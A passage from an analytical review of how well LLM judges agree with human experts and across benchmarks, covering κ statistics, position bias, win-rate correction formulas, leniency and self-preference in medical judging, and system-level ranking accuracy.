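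This design avoids some weaknesses of a two-expert check. The paper acknowledges 31 physicians for serving on its panels, so the reference does not depend on one pair of people. The second panels and the jury also had the same information when they tried to reproduce the first panel's scores: the diagnosis to be scored and the first panel's own diagnoses and reasoning.

The jury was stricter than the physicians and matched the first panels' scores exactly less often than the second panels did. But its ranking of the diagnoses was usually closer to the first panels' ranking. Its rank correlation with the first panels was higher than the second panels' in 75 to 100 per cent of random resamples of the 30 shared diagnoses, depending on the quality being scored. Rouillard and colleagues then calibrated the jury by fitting a curve that converts each model's scores to the physicians' scale without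 changing their order. On cases left out of the fitting, the calibrated jury matched or beat the second panels on every measure, including quadratic-weighted κ.

Calibration gives the jury an advantage, because nobody adjusted the second panels' scores to the first panels' scale. But calibration hardly affects the rank correlations, so they still support the central finding that, on this task, the jury was at least as good a substitute for the first panel as another panel of clinicians was. Agreement was only fair to moderate for both, so a judge can equal the available experts with a κ well below 0.88.

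The safety result is less certain. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel considered a diagnosis dangerous and another evaluator rated it at least three points safer. The rate was 4.2 per cent for the jury and 16.7 per cent for the second panels, and they estimate a probability of about 96 per cent that the jury's rate is truly lower. These rates are consistent with 4 errors in 95 dangerous diagnoses for the jury and 2 in 12 for the clinicians. The exact interval for 2 in 12 runs from 2 to 48 per cent, so the size of the jury's advantage is very unclear.

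Some of the jury's apparent errors came from mistakes by the experts or from information the jury lacked. In one case, the first panel marked a diagnosis as dangerous for leaving out tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. In another, the physicians knew the patient's age and the jury did not. Even a consensus of two specialists contains mistakes, and a judge that avoids them gets a lower agreement score.

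The three models' errors were not independent. Eight diagnoses had a severe error from at least one model, and five of these had one from a majority of the models. The jury's rate of 4.2 per cent was no better than that of o3 alone, at 3.2 per cent.

The jury also had the physicians' diagnoses, as the judge of medical images did in the study by Liu and colleagues, so the result does not extend to judges that must assess a case without them. Rouillard and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of clinical support in Rwanda, where the best LLM judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria. Those judges did worse on text in Kinyarwanda and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed. Clinicians from elsewhere might have missed those biases too, and would then have agreed with the judges more often.

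## The same judge tested on several benchmarks

Several of the validations described above cite the 2023 MT-Bench paper to justify using an LLM judge on different material. That argument works only if agreement measured on one benchmark carries over to another. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. Three of the judges could not be told apart by their κ on RewardBench, where each had 0.88 with the benchmark's labels. On JudgeBench, κ was 0.69 for GPT-oss 120B, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

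The table shows κ with each benchmark's labels for eight of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
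| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |

### Three kinds of label

The columns compare the judges with different kinds of labels, and MT-Bench's are human preferences. Its roughly 3,000 votes cover about 2,400 comparisons (80 questions, two turns and 15 pairings of six models), so most comparisons have only one or two votes. Zheng and colleagues reported human–human agreement that corresponds to a κ of about 0.45 to 0.50, with ties counted and chance agreement taken as one third. Opus 4.6's 0.489 is within that range. Even a judge that perfectly matched the voters' shared preferences would reach a κ of only about 0.7 against single votes.

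*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares a judge's choices with known correct answers, not with human ratings. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Opus 4.6's κ of 0.875 therefore measures agreement with an answer key and is not direct evidence of agreement with experts.

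RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, drawn from earlier datasets on chat, safety and reasoning, including MT-Bench. Its standard loading program always puts the chosen answer first, so every reference label is "first" and κ is 0 for every judge, however accurate. Norman and colleagues put the answers in random order and got κ values between 0.616 and 0.898.

When Opus 4.6's score goes from 0.489 on one benchmark to 0.875 on another, most of the change probably comes from the labels. Comparing two judges on the same benchmark is safer, and the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench is too large to be noise.

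### Raw agreement and "kappa deflation"

Norman and colleagues most emphasize kappa deflation, their term for the difference between raw agreement and κ. It averages 39 percentage points on MT-Bench, and they conclude that a judge with 85 per cent agreement has a κ of only about 0.48.

The arithmetic does not support this. Raw agreement of 85 per cent gives a κ of 0.70 with two evenly split labels, and about 0.78 with three, which is how the paper describes MT-Bench. The two figures probably don't match because they cover different items. The raw agreement leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, while κ appears to include them. A κ of 0.489 on three even labels corresponds to raw agreement of 66 per cent, which is what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

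The other two benchmarks have no tie labels, so they can serve as a check. When two labels are evenly split, the gap between raw agreement and κ equals one minus raw agreement, so the judges' average agreement gives the expected gap.

| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Gap expected with two even labels | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
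| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

The gap is close to what the formula predicts on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but much larger than predicted on MT-Bench, the only one of the three with ties.

The paper also attributes the differences between benchmarks to label balance, but it wrongly says that balanced labels raise chance agreement. They lower it, and a rare label raises it, as in the *KoAGE* validation. RewardBench, which the paper calls imbalanced, also has evenly split labels once the order of the answers is random. Its gap is small because the judges were right more often.

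This does not affect the κ values. But the 39 points mostly measure the effect of dropping ties, so raw agreement elsewhere should not be reduced by the same amount.

### Which changes of rank are real

Eleven of the 21 judges move by four or more places between benchmarks. The largest move is Llama 3.3 70B's, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper gives this as 14 places in some passages and 15 in others; its κ values give 15. It also says that Opus 4.6 is in the top three throughout, but it is fourth on RewardBench.)

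Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the κ values of the 13 judges from 5th to 17th place are within 0.035 of one another. Each κ would have a margin of error of about ±0.03 if the 2,391 comparisons were independent, but they come from only 80 questions, so the true margin is probably wider. GPT-5.4's 7th place and Claude Sonnet 4's 13th are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is the better judge of preferences. Llama's 20th place on JudgeBench is more reliable because its κ there is far below those of the judges in the middle of the table.

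Rank correlations calculated from the published ranks are 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of the others. A value of 1 means that two benchmarks put the judges in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Rankings transferred well between JudgeBench and RewardBench, which both separate strong judges from weak ones. They transferred poorly between either of these and MT-Bench, which uses noisy preference votes and gave nearly all the judges similar scores. The claim that rankings do not transfer is therefore too broad.

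Successive OpenAI models show the same pattern. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, κ rises from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but barely changes on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). An evaluator who relied on MT-Bench would have seen no reason to replace GPT-4o as a judge of difficult factual answers.

All these values depend on the settings each model was run with. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, to make the judges comparable. That probably matters most on JudgeBench, where o3-mini's accuracy rose from 71 to 81 per cent when Tan and colleagues let it reason more.

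### Judges that repeat themselves but favour a position

Norman and colleagues also tested judges for position bias by showing them each MT-Bench pair in both orders. Each answer appears first once, so an unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time. Position bias is the distance between the judge's actual rate and one half. It was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the highly repeatable judge mentioned earlier, and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose test–retest reliability was 0.988. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is from the same family as Flash.

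The paper calls this combination a paradox and says the most reproducible judges are among the least valid. Two judges are too few to establish this pattern, and the third most repeatable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has the highest κ on two of the three benchmarks.

A judge with low position bias can still reverse many verdicts when the answers are swapped, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the bias score. Minimax M2.7's position bias was only 0.020, but its verdict changed on 18 per cent of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed, almost as often as Qwen's. Some of those changes are ordinary inconsistency, since Minimax was also among the least repeatable judges. The share of reversed verdicts shows the problem for both judges.

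That share differs between benchmarks. The median rose from 9 per cent on MT-Bench to 17 per cent on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini went from 13 to 38 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B from 8 to 25 per cent, while Opus 4.6 fell from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent. Weaker judges seem to choose by position when they cannot identify the right answer. The main position-bias audit covered only MT-Bench, so its low values may not hold on harder material.

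Average test–retest reliability also fell, from 0.944 to 0.913. Zhu warns against reading such differences as changes in the judge, because a reliability coefficient depends partly on how much the scored answers vary.

### The earlier survey of 20 tasks

Researchers had already found large differences between tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models the same instructions that human raters had received for 20 datasets, with more than 70,000 items. (Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench.) GPT-4o's average κ with the human labels was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across datasets. Its κ was 0.84 for choosing the output that follows an instruction, 0.72 for checking summaries for factual consistency, 0.34 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and 0.01 for medical safety.

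Disagreement among the human raters explains only part of this. On the summaries, a single rater's agreement with the combined human label was 0.74, so GPT-4o was almost at human level. On the yes-or-no ratings of one dialogue dataset, the human figure was 0.88 and GPT-4o's was 0.24. The lowest values should also be read with caution, because on medical questions models often gave an explanation instead of the requested label, and the team replaced invalid responses with random ones, which pulls κ towards 0.

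The most useful comparison for transfer is between two versions of the instruction-following task. Mixtral 8x22B had a κ of 0.72 on natural examples but only 0.20 on adversarial ones, and GPT-4o fell from 0.84 to 0.58. An evaluator who validated either judge on the natural examples would have had little warning of its lower agreement on the adversarial ones.

All the models also correlated better with non-expert ratings than with expert ones, and matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text. The comparisons are between different datasets, so differences in the tasks may explain these patterns. The models are now obsolete and their levels of agreement are of historical interest, but agreement still varies widely between tasks in newer models, as the 21-judge results show.

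### Whether the judge could answer the question

A judge's knowledge of the subject may explain some of these differences. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses. The team dropped the 14 per cent on which the markers reached no clear verdict, which probably raises every κ that follows. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the team could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

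The table shows κ between the judge and human experts when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. "Own reference" means the judge saw its own earlier answer to the question.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
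| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its κ rose from 0.30 to 0.83 for the same responses when it was given an expert's answer (last column). It could compare answers well enough, but had not identified the right one on its own. Such questions are usually harder, but this improvement makes it unlikely that the low κ was mainly due to responses that are difficult for anyone to mark.

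This is a simple reason why a judge's κ can fail to transfer from one benchmark to another. If the labels are evenly split, κ on a mixed benchmark is roughly a weighted average of κ on its parts. Without references, GPT-4o would have a κ of about 0.73 on a benchmark where it can answer nine questions in ten, and 0.54 on one where it can answer half. Newer judges can answer more questions, but benchmark makers also look for questions that current models get wrong.

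Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, reach a different conclusion using 11 judges and 21 tasks. Their judges also did much better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. But those questions were easier, so the answers being judged were usually correct, and the judges' tendency to call answers correct would by itself improve their results. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the judged answer was right, the correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. They describe the two abilities as largely independent.

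That description is too strong. If a judge can answer half the questions and grades three-quarters of all answers correctly, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that it grades about 88 per cent correctly on questions it can answer and 62 per cent on those it can't, which is a large difference for an evaluator. Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test also avoids the problem that Lin and colleagues identified. Every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, so a bias towards calling answers correct cannot raise the judge's score.

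Still, a model's ability to answer questions is an imperfect guide to its ability to judge answers. Tan and colleagues found that four models solved JudgeBench questions about as often as they judged them correctly overall, but the two rates differed within individual subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88 per cent of the coding problems but picked the correct solution in only 64 per cent of the pairs. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59 per cent of the problems and judged 75 per cent of the pairs correctly. An evaluator should therefore check how often the judge can answer the benchmark's questions and treat a low rate as a warning, but a judge with a high rate still needs validation.

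Giving a judge reference answers changes its task as well as how likely it is to succeed. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), Mixtral 8x22B had a κ of 0.813 with the human consensus when grading answers to questions with known correct answers, higher than people typically reached with each other. The same model is last or nearly last on all three benchmarks in the 21-judge study.

### What else changes between benchmarks

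An LLM judge can agree with people more on one quality than on another, even when everything else stays the same. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on the same items under different rubrics. On task quality, which is fairly easy to verify, the average correlation between judge and human was 0.42, or 88 per cent of the correlation between humans. On two more subjective qualities it was 0.21 and 0.24, or 58 and 66 per cent of the human level. Dividing by the human level removes much of the effect of noisy labels, but a large difference remains. A κ for factual correctness is therefore poor evidence of how well a judge rates tone or insight, even on the same answers.

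A judge's agreement with humans also depends on the subject and source of the material, even within a single type of task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested three judges on several datasets of factual errors in summaries, and the best judge overall was not the best on every dataset. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges had a median κ of 0.22 with human votes on 4,000 comparisons between AI systems, less than half the level typical of MT-Bench.

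A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64 to 45 per cent, while GPT-4o's fell from 57 to 54. The pairs are answers to questions that the writing model gets right only some of the time, so they are especially hard for that model to judge. A benchmark maker who validates a judge on other systems' answers and then uses it on answers from its own model could see a similar drop.

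If the better systems on a benchmark also write longer answers, a judge that prefers length will agree with experts for a poor reason, and its κ will fall on benchmarks where the answers are equally long. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists they already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 per cent of the time. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, which is encouraging but covers only one prompt and one benchmark.

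A judge can also become less accurate as the systems it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older, weaker systems. On mathematics problems, all of these judges became less accurate when the pairs came from newer, stronger systems. Retraining on newer answers helped, but judges still did worse on questions that had not been in their training data. This evidence is indirect, because most benchmarks use a general model with a prompt instead of a specially trained judge. Still, a prompt tuned on last year's answers could become less reliable in a similar way. The judge itself can also change, since providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name.

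### What a held-out benchmark would add

A held-out benchmark is one that the evaluator did not use to choose the judge or write its prompt. Suppose a judge has a κ of 0.88 on the benchmark its makers tuned it for. A similar κ on a held-out benchmark, with the judge and its prompt unchanged, would suggest that the first result does not depend on one set of questions or one team's conventions. A much lower κ would show that the first result did not carry over, but it would not identify the cause.

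The second benchmark needs the same kind of label as the first. If a team had found a κ of 0.88 for Opus 4.6 on RewardBench and then 0.49 on MT-Bench, the drop would have looked like a failure, although the voters on MT-Bench agree with one another no better than that. Reporting human–human agreement on both benchmarks would prevent this mistake. Norman and colleagues recommend using both a preference benchmark and a correctness benchmark in their validation protocol. This gives a broader picture of a judge, but the two κ values measure different things.

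With 100 evenly split items in each sample, a drop in κ from 0.88 to 0.70 is only about twice its standard error, so smaller drops would easily go unnoticed. A single extra benchmark is also only one example of transfer. Between RewardBench and JudgeBench, κ changed by 0.004 for Opus 4.6 but by 0.273 for GPT-5.4.

Benchmark makers who only want to score their existing 5,000 answers should test the judge on a random sample of those answers, and their κ does not need to transfer to another benchmark. If they add subjects or score newly released systems, they need evidence that it transfers. They can check this with less work than testing on several benchmarks by tuning the judge without any answers from one subject or one recent system, then having the experts label a sample of those answers.

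## From agreement on single items to the right ranking and the right judge

People read a benchmark mainly to learn which system is better and by how much, not to see single verdicts. Whether the benchmark gets this right depends on how the judge's errors add up over thousands of answers. κ reflects how many errors the judge makes, but not which system they favor.

### One kappa, several win rates

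Suppose an LLM judge compares systems A and B on 5,000 questions and picks A in 55 per cent of them. Experts have labelled 100 of these comparisons as a validation set, picking each system 50 times. The judge disagrees with the experts on six, so κ is 0.88.

Sensitivity is the share of A's true wins, as decided by the experts, that the judge also gives to A. Specificity is the same share for B. When the reference labels are evenly split, κ equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A κ of 0.88 therefore means that the two add up to 1.88, but it doesn't determine either value, and both are needed to calculate A's true win rate from the judge's verdicts.

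| The judge's six errors | Sensitivity | Specificity | A's true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All favour A | 1.00 | 0.88 | 48.9% |
| Five favour A, one favours B | 0.98 | 0.90 | 51.1% |
| Three favour each system | 0.94 | 0.94 | 55.7% |
| One favours A, five favour B | 0.90 | 0.98 | 60.2% |
| All favour B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 62.5% |

In every row κ is 0.88 and the judge reports 55 per cent. In the first row, B is the better system.

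The last column follows from the two ways in which A can get a win from the judge. Either A deserved it and the judge noticed, or B deserved it and the judge was wrong:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second row, this is (0.55 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.511. Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for published results. An evaluator would apply it as follows:

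1. Draw a random sample of the comparisons between A and B, and have experts pick the winners without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. Among the pairs that the experts gave to A, find the share that the judge also gave to A. This is the sensitivity. The same share for B is the specificity.
3. Run the judge on all the other comparisons and record A's win rate.
4. Put the three numbers into the formula.
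5. Calculate an interval that allows for the uncertainty in all three.

The last step matters because the correction rests on very few errors. Write p for the reported rate, θ for the true rate, s₁ for sensitivity and s₀ for specificity. If the judge makes n comparisons and the experts give m₁ validation pairs to A and m₀ to B, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

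In the third row, this gives an interval of about 50 to 61 per cent. Without the correction, 5,000 comparisons would seem to fix A's win rate to within 1.4 points. Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from having only 100 expert labels. Six errors are also too few to tell which row applies, since a judge that favours neither system would produce a split at least as uneven as five to one about 22 per cent of the time.

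Many validations record only whether the judge and the expert preferred the first or the second answer, so they could not show how the judge's errors split between the two systems even with more errors. If the order is random, errors that favour system A fall about equally on both positions. The evaluator has to sort the errors by system to see the split.

### Errors that differ between systems

When a judge marks each answer separately as pass or fail, leniency raises both systems' scores but need not change their ranking. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that the measured difference between two systems' pass rates equals the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If J is 0.88, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.8 points.

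This holds only if the judge has the same error rates for both systems. Suppose system C truly passes on 60 per cent of its answers and system D on 57 per cent. The judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.94 on C's answers, but it is more lenient with D's, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.90. J is 0.88 in both cases. The judge passes 58.8 per cent of C's answers and 60.2 per cent of D's, so it ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

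The correction formula does not help if the evaluator calculates one sensitivity and one specificity for both systems together. The pooled values are about 0.96 and 0.92, which give corrected rates of 57.7 and 59.3 per cent, so D is still ahead, by slightly more than before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this problem in comparisons between models and finds that its effect grows as 1/J, so it is mild for a judge with a J of 0.88 and severe for a poor one. Estimating the error rates separately for each system fixes the problem but requires a separate set of expert labels for each.

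### Lenient judges in a medical test

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) gives a real example of one-sided error. Afrasyab cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would note that information was missing, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges had decided.

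The human majority accepted 27 of the 50 replies, or 54 per cent. All four judges accepted more:

| Judge | Replies accepted | Too lenient | Too strict | κ with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 16 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 | 4 | 0.43 |

GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of the 23 replies that the humans rejected. A developer who relied on it would greatly underestimate how often models give confident answers without the necessary information.

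In the study, Afrasyab and one of the clinicians also had a κ of exactly 0.88, agreeing on 47 of 50 replies. The two independent clinicians had a κ of only 0.47 with each other. One accepted 52 per cent of the replies and the other 70 per cent. Measured against the second clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient, and Grok was slightly stricter than the human. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may hold different but defensible policies, one preferring to clarify before advising and the other accepting conditional advice. How lenient the judges are therefore depends partly on which policy the benchmark's designers choose.

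The correction formula stops being useful with a judge as weak as GPT-5.5, whose J against the human majority is about 0.27. GPT-5.5 accepted 94 per cent of Opus 4.8's replies and 72 per cent of Gemini's, which the formula would correct to 91 and 9 per cent. The 9 per cent is not credible, because the formula assumes that GPT-5.5 is equally lenient with both models and uses a specificity estimated from 23 replies. The variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², so it is about 14 times what it would be with a perfect judge, compared with 1.3 times at a J of 0.88.

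When Afrasyab first ran the study with GPT-5.5 as the only judge, GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest rate of overconfident replies, at 14 per cent. With the three judges from other companies, its rate rose to 30 per cent and it fell to third of four, behind Grok. Part of this change reflects general leniency rather than favouritism, because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge of every model's replies. Adjusting for this leniency reduces its advantage from judging itself from 16 points to about 11, and the interval for GPT-5.5 alone includes zero.

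Across all four companies, the evidence that judges favour their own company's model is somewhat better. Of the 24 ways to pair the four judges with the four models, the real pairing produced the largest apparent favouritism, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. Because the study included only one model per company, it cannot distinguish a preference for the company from a preference for a familiar style.

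In Afrasyab's results, GPT-5.5 falls to last place and Gemini's own model moves up to third when Gemini is the only judge. This contradicts his conclusion that the ranking is stable except when GPT-5.5 is the only judge. The difference is four replies out of 50, so it may be chance, but an evaluator who used only Gemini would have published a different ranking.

### Rare faults

A judge can agree with experts on nearly every answer and still miss the cases that matter most. Suppose experts fail 50 of 100 answers, five of them for a dangerous error, and the judge passes all five. If the judge makes only one other mistake, the six disagreements give a κ of about 0.88.

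Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured this kind of failure. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. Some pairs are faulty because native speakers do not prefer the sentence that the benchmark labels acceptable. Tang and Qu tested whether language models could find these faulty pairs. This task differs from judging a system's answers, but evaluators validate both in the same way.

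Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs from the BLiMP benchmark, each rated by about 20 people. For 19 of the pairs, at most half the raters chose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu repeatedly drew small panels from the raters and compared both the panels and the models with the remaining raters.

| Who checked the English pairs | Agreement with the other raters' majority | Share of faulty pairs found |
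|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 |
| Five people, majority vote | 0.934 | 0.44 |
| Three LLMs, each choosing the better sentence | 0.937 to 0.953 | 0.09 to 0.20 |

A program that approved every pair would agree with the raters about 94 per cent of the time and find no faults. The LLMs behaved much like that program, and each agreed with the raters at least as often as the five-person panel did. The problem would have been partly visible in κ, which I estimate from the published detection rates at about 0.1 to 0.2 for the LLMs and 0.3 for the panel. But κ would not have separated the LLMs from a single person, whose κ is also just under 0.2. That person finds far more of the faults than the LLMs do but raises many more false alarms, and κ combines the two kinds of error into one number.

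The detection rates are imprecise because there were only 19 faulty pairs. A second benchmark, in Quebec French, had 112. The LLMs found 38 to 46 per cent of these, close to the human rate of about 50 per cent, and agreed with the majority less often than the five-person panel did. The extreme gap between agreement and detection therefore appeared only in English. Asking the LLMs to rate each sentence separately raised detection in both languages, but most of the pairs they flagged were not faulty.

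The LLMs' false alarms also tended to fall on pairs that other models got wrong more often. Tang and Qu tested ten small open models on the pairs that people supported. The models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs that the main LLM filter had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs would raise the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. A Dutch replication, with the method fixed in advance, found the same effects, but smaller (13.4 and 1.6 points). The filter and the tested models probably learned from similar text and so misjudge the same unusual but correct sentences.

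The order of the ten models hardly changed, with at most 2 of the 45 pairs swapping places. The filter's errors helped all the models, so they distorted the scores much more than the ranking.

### Item level and system level

Random errors affect a ranking less than they affect single verdicts. Suppose A truly wins 60 per cent of comparisons and a judge with symmetric errors has a J of only 0.25. A's measured win rate will be 52.5 per cent, which still puts A ahead, but distinguishing that from 50 per cent takes about 1,500 comparisons. With a J of 0.88, the measured rate would be 58.8 per cent, and about 125 comparisons would be enough.

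*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the study of 4,000 comparisons with human votes, lets readers compare each judge's item-level κ with its ranking of the nine systems. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings. It is the share of system pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Judge | κ with human votes | τ with human ranking | System pairs in the human order |
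|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |

None of these κ values is better than "fair" by the usual labels, yet two of the judges came close to the human ranking. Each κ compares the judge with individual user votes, which are noisy, but the noise largely cancels out over more than a hundred votes per pair of systems. Where Haiku and Flash-Lite favored the same system as the human votes, 25 of their verdicts were usually enough to find the winner, while about a third of the pairs needed at least 50 human votes.

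The typical τ was 0.67, although the authors had predicted it would exceed 0.8. Collecting more verdicts would not correct the weaker judges' rankings, because their errors favour particular systems. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 system pairs with a clear human winner, and seven of those conclusions were right. A second judge does not always expose such errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite, from different companies, were both wrong about the same one of the 23 pairs, so checking either against the other would have confirmed the mistake. Because the voters were ordinary users, the study shows which judges predict users' preferences but does not show which would match experts. The two larger Claude models may differ from the users for good reasons.

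Hwang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with experts. They examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that scores long research reports on computer science. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assesses whether the report covers the necessary points, whether its paragraphs are relevant, whether its claims have supporting citations, and whether the cited sources support the claims. The overall score is the average of these four scores.

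The team hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, an expert read reports by three of the six systems and ranked them, which took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts ranked every set. Each set of three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, for a total of 600. The team then measured how well the judge's scores matched the experts' preferences, both for single comparisons and for the six systems' overall order.

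| | All comparisons | Only those where the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the experts' winner | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Item-level τ | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| System-level τ | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| System-level τ without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The system-level correlation is higher, as expected. But with six systems, a τ of 0.40 means that the judge puts only 10 or 11 of the 15 pairs in the experts' order. The stronger results depend on leaving out Elicit, which the judge rated higher than the experts did. The team suspects that its own reformatting made Elicit's reports less appealing to the experts. That may be right, but the team chose to exclude Elicit after seeing the disagreement. A system-level check should catch a judge that overrates one system, so 0.40 is the safer figure. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are best suited to validating a judge's ranking of systems.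 Their data support using these preferences at the system level rather than the item level, but are weaker evidence that this judge's ranking is right.

Replacing the judge made little difference. With other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreement on single comparisons ranged from 51.5 to 57.1 per cent, and system-level τ from 0.40 to 0.53. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the experts, who valued different qualities in a report. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to citations.

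The team also varied how well the experts knew the subject. In the "near-expert" condition, four experts each chose five existing questions in or near their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research. They rated the four qualities separately before ranking the reports, which took about 90 minutes per set. The judge picked the near-experts' winner in 65.0 per cent of 60 comparisons and the deep experts' winner in 57.3 per cent of 75. Item-level τ fell from 0.50 to 0.25.

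Hwang and colleagues infer that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. This is plausible, but the 8-point drop is smaller than its standard error, and the deep-expert condition used different questions and replaced Elicit with another system. The direction of the difference also varied by criterion, with the judge agreeing more with the deep experts on relevance (54.7 against 43.3 per cent) and less on whether claims had supporting citations (53.3 against 63.3).

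In a follow-up, the team showed the experts the judge's reasoning wherever the judge had disagreed with them about relevance. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. If experts see a judge's explanation before labelling, those who know the topic less well may follow it, which would raise κ without making the judge any better.

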